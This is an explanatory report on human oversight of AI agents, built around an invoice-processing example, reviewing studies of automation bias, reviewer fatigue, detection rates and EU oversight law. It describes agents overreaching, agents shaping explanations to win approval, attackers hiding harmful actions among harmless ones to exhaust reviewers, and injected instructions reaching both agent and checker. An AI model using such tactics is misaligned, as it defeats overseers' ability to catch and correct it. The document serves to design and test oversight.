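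The researchers tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern. In a second phase, they compared the best agent working alone, people working alone, and people who supervised that agent and could take over at any time. Supervision helped the agent avoid more dark patterns, but the pairs still fell for some. Supervisors tended to focus too narrowly, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling, and found the job mentally demanding. People working alone fell for dark patterns out of habit, while agents did so because they put finishing the task first.

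These agents date from early 2025, and newer ones may recognise more of the traps. The supervisors' problem seems less likely to disappear with a better model. Someone watching an agent fill in a form can easily follow its movements and miss a box that it leaves ticked, whereas they would have to look at each box if they filled in the form themselves.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Reviewers miss mistakes for at least two reasons that organisations often confuse. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Another is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering too many requests.

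A biased approver at the invoice company may study an invoice carefully but interpret everything on it in light of the word "matched", while a tired approver doesn't study it at all. Fatigue builds up over hundreds of invoices, but bias can affect the first one of the morning. The remedies also differ and can conflict. Halving the number of requests would help the tired approver but wouldn't make the biased one more sceptical. Making approvers reach their own verdict before they see the agent's might reduce bias, but the extra work could increase fatigue.

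Fatigue seems a poor explanation for Yan's results. The day had only 18 actions, and people with standing rules approved more overreach even though they received fewer requests than those who approved everything. The medical experiments also involve too few cases for fatigue to matter much, so they mainly measure bias.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine suits this kind of experiment because researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis and plant a wrong answer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for one such trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. In summer 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting advice from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately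 put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the faulty cases was about 28 points.

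The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests bad advice is worse, since wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check. The invoice company could therefore help its approver by showing the original order beside each payment instead of in another program.

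An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested classifications, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

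In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations. This doesn't contradict the mammogram figures, because it is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, while the mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice. If the invoice agent misread 1% of invoices and the approver accepted every one, for example, the approver's mistakes would affect only 1% of invoices, but the approver would have caught none of the agent's errors. The pathology result is encouraging about the software as a whole, but it doesn't measure how well the pathologists catch its mistakes.

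### Explanations and citations

A reviewer who can see an AI system's reasoning should be able to look for flaws in it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. The researchers randomly gave them either no AI advice or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, with any mistakes left in.

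| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with short reasons | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80%, counting the first on the list |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

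Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column offers little support for this conclusion, since radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the advice. It was no longer significant when they kept only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, but this removed cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

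The result for the ranked list is the more useful warning. Radiologists often adopted the list's first item when it was wrong, even though the format resembles the way doctors are taught to reason and seems to encourage them to consider alternatives. The percentages aren't strictly comparable across formats, because the model made its mistakes on different cases in each.

Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations didn't remove the harm from systematically biased advice, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Citations can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone. For each question, the doctors then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

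Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse. But in 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the system was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so a doctor who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, a citation that looks relevant seems to make a wrong answer harder to reject, and the order number an invoice agent attaches to every match is similar to a citation.

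### Confidence signals, forced pauses and training

A system could also show the reviewer how confident it is. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* registers a randomised trial of this idea with 50 participants. Doctors in the intervention group see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because the trial tests the two together, a difference between the groups could come from either. Confidence signals would have helped little with most of the agents in the Princeton study, whose confidence predicted their mistakes poorly on customer service tasks.

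Forcing people to think before they accept an answer might help more. According to the title of a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Yan cites, such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance. One way is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. All the doctors in the citation study did this, but in the 48 decisions where they were right and the system was wrong, they still gave up the right answer about a third of the time. They might have given it up more often without committing first, but the study had no comparison to show this.

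Training alone isn't enough for people to catch an AI system's mistakes. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk, credits training with a 27.5-point gain in accuracy in another trial. But *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), which appears to be that trial's registration, describes a plan to train every doctor and compare those with and without access to ChatGPT-4o. If so, the gain would show the effect of AI access on trained doctors, not the effect of the training.

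### Whether the person adds anything

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an example from the same year, a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

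Later trials have found more benefit from doctors working with AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI help improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion. Neither trial showed that the doctor and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

These results alone don't justify removing the invoice company's approver, because the trials measure average accuracy on written cases and the approver is there mainly to prevent a rare, expensive failure. The doctors also had much the same case description as the model. An approver who just rereads the invoice is in a similar position and may add little, unlike one who phones the supplier.

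### When output grows faster than the time to review it

Reviewers in the experiments have a handful of cases and time to think, but at work an AI system can also increase the amount that people have to check. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 changes in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

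The number of changes the company produced roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest without it, although an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

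The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't increase, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch, or perhaps people had never caught many. But the measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its growth in output is probably larger than most firms would see.

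Public code shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive AI users account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

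Automated reviewers don't necessarily reduce human reviewers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that the maintainers of software projects had more work after adopting GitHub's AI reviewer, because people and bots submitted more changes. In a survey of 2,590 developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI for reviews didn't report less difficulty keeping up. Respondents also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. If the invoice agent lets the company handle 2,000 invoices a week instead of 1,000, its approver will probably spend about half as long on each unless the company adds another approver.

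### What people say they check

Surveys are cheaper than experiments, but they record only what people believe or are willing to admit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

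In some respects these answers match what people do. In the survey, 76.6% said they take more care over requests to change or delete something or to gain extra privileges. Yan's participants showed the same pattern when they had to approve every action, allowing the airport call far more often than the permanent deletion. The survey's reports of growing carelessness also fit the rise in approvals without comment at the software company.

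People's answers match behaviour less well when they describe firm limits. In the survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. In Yan's experiment, between 35% and 74% of people approved a request to read private messages, depending on the design. This comparison is loose, because the two groups had different jobs and the messages in the experiment were fictional. Yan's experiment also allows a closer comparison, because participants answered questions about the same kinds of action before the simulated day began. People with standing rules faced 56 requests for overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider, but a company shouldn't treat a stated limit as a control.

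People may also overestimate how well they understand an agent. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described understanding them only partly or not at all. Surveys can't measure the share of mistakes people catch, and are probably most useful for finding out why people stop checking.

### Measuring the company's own approver

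The invoice company can't assume its approvers will catch mistakes at the rates found in these experiments. Yan's participants faced overreach in 7 of 18 actions, and the Pakistani doctors faced errors in three of six cases. An approver who sees about one mistake in every 100 invoices may be much less alert.

The company can measure its own detection rate by planting mistakes. Suppose the finance manager adds 20 false payments to the weekly batches over ten weeks and sets the payment system to reject them even if someone approves them. The approver knows tests will happen but not when. If the approver catches 12, the measured rate is 60%, although with only 20 trials the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%.

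The company can use the same test to look for the cause. The manager could put ten false payments near the start of a batch and ten near the end. If the approver catches nine of the first ten but only three of the last ten, fatigue is the likely explanation. To look for automation bias, the manager could remove the word "matched" from half of the false payments and see whether the approver catches more of those.

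Some of the planted mistakes should involve a changed bank account. The approver could miss every one of these without being biased or tired, because the approval screen shows only names and totals.

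## Deciding which outputs and actions a person must check

Once the invoice company knows what share of planted mistakes its approver catches, it can work out which invoices are worth a person's time. Let p be the probability that the agent got an invoice wrong, d the detection rate, L the loss the company avoids by catching the mistake, and c the cost of the check. A check saves money only if the invoice is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves p × d × L. It pays when

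p × d × L > c

or, dividing both sides by p × d, when L is greater than c / (p × d).

Suppose 2% of invoices contain errors, including misread amounts, wrong matches and duplicates (the figures here and below are illustrative). A reviewer catches 70% of these errors, and each check takes staff time worth £3. Checking an invoice is then worthwhile if an error in it would cost more than £3 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about £214. If tired reviewers catch only 30% of errors, this threshold rises to £500, so fewer invoices are worth checking.

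L is often much less than the amount on the invoice. A misread amount costs the company £40 on average, and the company recovers some of that. If the agent misreads 1% of invoices, a £3 check saves at most £0.28, so the company should leave these mistakes to the monthly comparison with suppliers' statements. Checking a changed bank account can save much more. The company's supplier list changes about 312 times a year, and if one of those changes is false, p is about 0.3%. When a £60,000 payment depends on the account, a £10 phone call that catches 90% of false changes saves about £173 on average.

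The rule assumes that reviewers never stop a correct invoice and that a caught mistake costs nothing more. To drop these assumptions, let f be the share of correct invoices that reviewers wrongly hold, F the cost of each such delay, and r the cost of correcting a mistake once someone has caught it. A check then pays when

p × d × (L − r) > c + (1 − p) × f × F

If reviewers wrongly hold 5% of correct invoices at £10 each, and a correction costs £15, the threshold rises from £214 to about £264.

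The company can also check too little if it relies on average losses or underestimates p. The rule treats one loss of £60,000 like 1,500 losses of £40, although only the large one might leave the company unable to pay its staff. After 300 test invoices without a failure, the cautious value for p is the 1% upper bound, not zero.

### Spending limited attention

The rule also leaves out the effect of each check on the next. Suppose the reviewer has 30 hours a week, enough to spend just under two minutes on each of 1,000 invoices or six minutes on each of 300. In a typical week, 20 of the 1,000 are wrong.

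| Plan (illustrative) | Wrong invoices among those checked | Detection rate | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,000 quickly | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Check the 300 riskiest carefully | 15 | 0.7 | About 10 |
| Check 300 at random carefully | 6 | 0.7 | About 4 |

Checking fewer invoices is better only if the company can tell which ones are risky. The 300 must contain at least nine of the 20 mistakes to beat a quick look at everything. The company could rank invoices by amount, by whether the supplier is new and by whether an order number is missing. It should use the agent's confidence only if tests have shown that it separates right answers from wrong ones. It should rank by p × L instead of p alone, because a small chance of error on a £40,000 invoice can matter more than a large chance on a £40 one.

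The organisation also has to keep the reviewer's six minutes from shrinking as the agent handles more invoices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load for each person, set separately for each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch. In the example, payments beyond the maximum load would wait until the next day. The finance director may dislike the delay, but without it the reviewer would check payments faster and less well, and nobody could tell from the log.

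Many reviewers also have other work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. It criticises developers for measuring an agent's success mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, as if human oversight were unrelated to the system's quality.

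### A simulation of tired reviewers

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer can make a system less safe. The paper uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Software scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer.

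Turan simulated the human reviewer with a formula in which the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the detection rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
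|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The formula also has no term for rest, so breaks would not help the simulated reviewer. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in a week of invoices, so companies should not copy the 64%. Turan varied only when fatigue begins, not the rate of decline, so the simulation doesn't show how steep fatigue has to be for the effect to appear. A company would have to plant mistakes to find out whether its own reviewers catch fewer of them as their load grows.

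Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but a company that tells its staff to "check risky actions" should expect them to disagree about which actions are risky. Turan limits the argument to such matters of judgement. Where the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, the paper recommends measuring the person and the software against it and using whichever does better. Most questions about an invoice are of this type because they have a factual answer, such as whether the account belongs to the supplier.

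### Attackers can aim at what nobody checks

A ranking based on past mistakes works only while future mistakes resemble them, and someone committing fraud can deliberately make an invoice look low-risk. If a dishonest supplier already on file learns that nobody looks at invoices under £500, it can bill £490 for goods it never delivered and do the same the next week, and none of these invoices will be among the 300 that a person checks.

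An attacker can also wear out the reviewer. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one harmful action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who began to tire after checking 25, adding 50 harmless actions got the harmful one through 40% of the time. When the software sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions, but it succeeded about 80% of the time with 250. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates real attacks of this sort, including harmless-looking summaries written to exploit a reviewer's trust in automation.

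Random sampling partly protects against the dishonest supplier, because nobody can predict which invoices a sample will miss. Suppose the company checks a random 5% of the 700 invoices outside the ranking, or 35 a week, and 20 of the 700 are false. The probability that the sample includes at least one false invoice is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the reviewer detects 70% of the false invoices they check, each false invoice has a 3.5% chance of being sampled and caught, and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 51%. If the supplier sends 20 false invoices every week, the company has a 94% chance of catching at least one within four weeks.

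A thief would do better to submit false invoices one at a time. With a 3.5% chance of catching each one, about 28 would get through on average before the first was caught. At just under £500 each, that comes to nearly £14,000. Sampling 20% would reduce this to about six invoices and £3,000, but would take 14 of the reviewer's 30 hours. If someone tries a single theft of £60,000, a 5% sample will miss it 19 times in 20.

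The company therefore also needs hard limits on what the agent can do without a person checking, and these have to be in the payment system, not in the agent's instructions. The system could refuse any unchecked payment over £500, any payment to an account that nobody has confirmed, and more than £1,000 a month in unchecked payments to one supplier. The £500 limit rules out the large theft. The monthly limit spreads 28 false invoices over more than a year, and in that time a budget holder may ask where the goods are.

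The sample is also the company's only evidence about the invoices ranked as safe. If the 35 weekly checks keep turning up mistakes, the ranking is wrong. The agent shouldn't be able to read or influence the program that draws the sample, and reviewers shouldn't know which invoices came from the sample, because they may assume those are safe.

### When to check before the agent acts

A person can check an action before or after it happens. Checking afterwards is often less disruptive because nothing has to wait, and it is good enough if the company can undo the mistake. Checking beforehand makes sense when a mistake would do a lot of damage or be impossible to reverse, when the input is unlike anything in the tests, when no independent automatic test exists, or when the law requires it.

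Most of these conditions correspond to terms in the rule. If nobody can reverse an action, the avoidable loss is larger because a later check could not prevent any of it. If the input is unfamiliar, p is unknown. A good automatic test reduces c to almost nothing, and a person then needs to see only the cases that fail it. A legal duty applies regardless of the calculation.

| Action (illustrative) | What matters most | Sensible check |
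|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment under £500 to an established supplier | Small loss, partly recoverable | A random sample |
| Draft a payment over £5,000 | Large loss | A person compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note before release |
| Draft a payment for a supplier's first invoice | Unfamiliar input | A person checks before release |
| Mark an invoice as matched | Reversible until the payment leaves | Software compares amounts and quantities with the order; a person sees the exceptions |
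| Email a supplier | Nobody can recall the message | Software blocks other suppliers' prices; a person reads messages to new addresses |
| Change a bank account | Large loss, hard to reverse, no automatic test | A person phones the old number |

The same action can belong in different rows of the table, depending on the circumstances. An automatic comparison with the order is normally enough to check a £300 payment, but if the purchasing database is down and the agent can't open the order, a person has to take over. The company should write such conditions into the software, because staff under pressure to clear a backlog are unlikely to remember them.

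### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if the cause of a mistake wouldn't also make the checker miss it. The green tick on the invoice company's payment screen wasn't an independent check, because the agent had written both of the numbers being compared. Having a second clerk read the same screen wouldn't be independent either. A delivery note that the warehouse filled in by hand is independent, unless the supplier has an accomplice in the warehouse.

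A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account of its work is also not independent. Lumbroso argues that an agent that succeeds by getting approval will learn what its supervisor accepts, and may come to shape its explanations to get that approval. He proposes that every important choice be reported with the condition that would have reversed it. "Matched to order 4417 because the amounts agree" gives the approver little to test if the supplier has three orders for the same amount. With "Matched to 4417 and not 4471 because the delivery note names 4417", the approver knows which document to open. The agent could invent this reason too, but a person could catch the invention by checking the delivery note. Lumbroso also proposes that each report name what the agent did not verify, which for a changed account might be "nobody has phoned the supplier".

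Lumbroso's examples come from his own work and have no comparison group. The experiments he cites are better evidence. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same with language models, but people relied on the models more selectively when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency. The finding about sources seems to conflict with the dermatology study, where a relevant-looking source made wrong answers harder to reject. The difference may be whether people check the claim against the source or are simply reassured by its presence.

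A second model can check an agent's work cheaply and without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend having redundant agents check one another's outputs and using a secondary agent to compare new tasks with policy before the first agent acts. These checks are weak when the checker shares the first agent's weaknesses, as it probably will if both run on the same model. If both read the same email, an instruction hidden in it can reach both. Buying the checker from another developer offers only limited protection, because one attack in the 2026 prompt injection competition worked against nine different models. A checker that sees the first agent's explanation may also be persuaded by it, as people are.

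The checker becomes more useful when it has different information. The company could give it the order, the delivery note and the draft payment, but not the supplier's email, and ask only whether the three agree. Ordinary software might do this check just as well, and more predictably.

The company should collect the invoices its agent got wrong and count how many of those the checker stops. Suppliers may advertise a checker's overall accuracy, but when mistakes are rare, a program that approves every invoice also has high overall accuracy.

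### Approval rules in official guidance and EU law

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Many products make this rule easy to break. An agent that accepts a false invoice because of a planted sentence will also treat the invoice as routine, so it won't ask for approval. The guidance also recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent can add cases to the approval queue but can't remove any. In the example, the payment system would send every payment over £5,000 to a person, and the agent could also send a puzzling £200 one.

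The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require prior approval for those with a high impact. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. An agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve those with high stakes. They also advise organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. The guidance doesn't give a number for "high", so each organisation has to choose its own. The threshold rule is a reasonable way to do that.

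An approval step can let a person edit an action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a "return of control" for others, in which a person can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. An approver who can correct the amount of a payment has less reason to let a small mistake pass than one who must reject the payment and start again.

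In the EU, some organisations will have a legal duty to follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Software that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, but software that ranks the same company's job applicants could well be.

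For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the organisation acts on it. If each catches 70% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91%. They will catch fewer if the second person checks less carefully after seeing the first one's signature. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

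None of this applies yet. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. They cover systems already in use before the relevant date only if the design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

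It will be hard to tell who complies with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but can't see whether a reviewer is aware of automation bias. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch mistakes, and an organisation could satisfy a lenient inspector with a training certificate. Checking whether reviewers catch planted mistakes would give much better evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting mistakes to test oversight, and says this also helps keep reviewers engaged and skilled.

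### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such policies can do harm. It examines 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows some government use of facial recognition if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions.

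These policies let a government use a controversial algorithm as long as a person oversees it, but most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight required. He argues that the requirement therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place while removing the main objection to using it. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch it. The invoice company's weekly approval could work the same way. It lets the finance director assure the board that a person approves every payment, and that person can then be blamed for the £60,000 mistake.

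A reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes is better than none if the organisation would have used the system anyway. But suppose an algorithm makes 100 harmful mistakes a year and reviewers catch 60. If the old process made 20, and the agency replaced it only because the reviewers made the algorithm seem safe, the public now suffers 40 harmful mistakes a year instead of 20. Green objects to this reassurance, so the reviewers' detection rate alone isn't enough to refute the objection.

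Another reply is that the evidence may not carry over to real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight uses artificial tasks and indirect measures, while much of the rest is conceptual. Experienced staff with real money at stake may do better than volunteers in an experiment, although busy staff may do worse. This weakens the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. It weakens Green's practical conclusion less, because he wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they depend on it.

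Human oversight also has purposes besides catching errors. Someone wrongly refused a benefit needs a person who can listen and reverse the decision, even if that person would never have noticed the mistake unprompted. Green doesn't propose abolishing human oversight or banning algorithms. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly calls oversight a necessary safeguard, but criticises current assumptions about human judgement and what institutions are responsible for.

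Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. However, an agency that wants the system will write a favourable justification, and the public review may be brief. A private company has no public review, but it could still prepare the written justification and evidence, and have its auditors check what share of planted mistakes its reviewers catch before the board approves the agent.

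Green seems right about who should have to prove what. His general pessimism about reviewers is harder to apply to a particular company, because how well a review works depends so much on whether the reviewer glances at a screen or phones the supplier.

### Leaving the task with people

Green also argues that governments should not use an algorithm that is badly suited to a decision, even with human oversight. Any adopter can likewise decide not to use a system, but the threshold rule can hide this option. The rule shows whether a check is worth its cost, which can be true even for a task that the company should never have delegated.

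To decide whether to delegate the work, the company has to compare the total cost of each arrangement. With the agent, it pays for the agent, the check and the mistakes the reviewer misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L per item. Without the agent, it pays for a clerk and the clerk's mistakes.

For bank details, the expected loss far exceeds the saving. The list changes six times a week, and typing in each change takes about £3 of a clerk's time, so the agent would save at most £936 a year. If the agent would accept one false change a year without a check, and phoning the supplier catches 90% of those, the expected loss is still £6,000 a year. A clerk might also accept a false change, but a clerk who phones the supplier can type in the new number during the call, so the agent saves almost no work and adds a way for strangers to reach the supplier list.

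Delegation is also pointless when checking takes as long as doing the task. If an approver has to read a whole contract to verify the agent's summary of it, the summary saves time only if several other people will use it.

Sometimes it is better to eliminate the task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent. For example, a stationery supplier that sends a company 40 £20 invoices a month could instead send one for £800, which a clerk could check against the deliveries in a few minutes.
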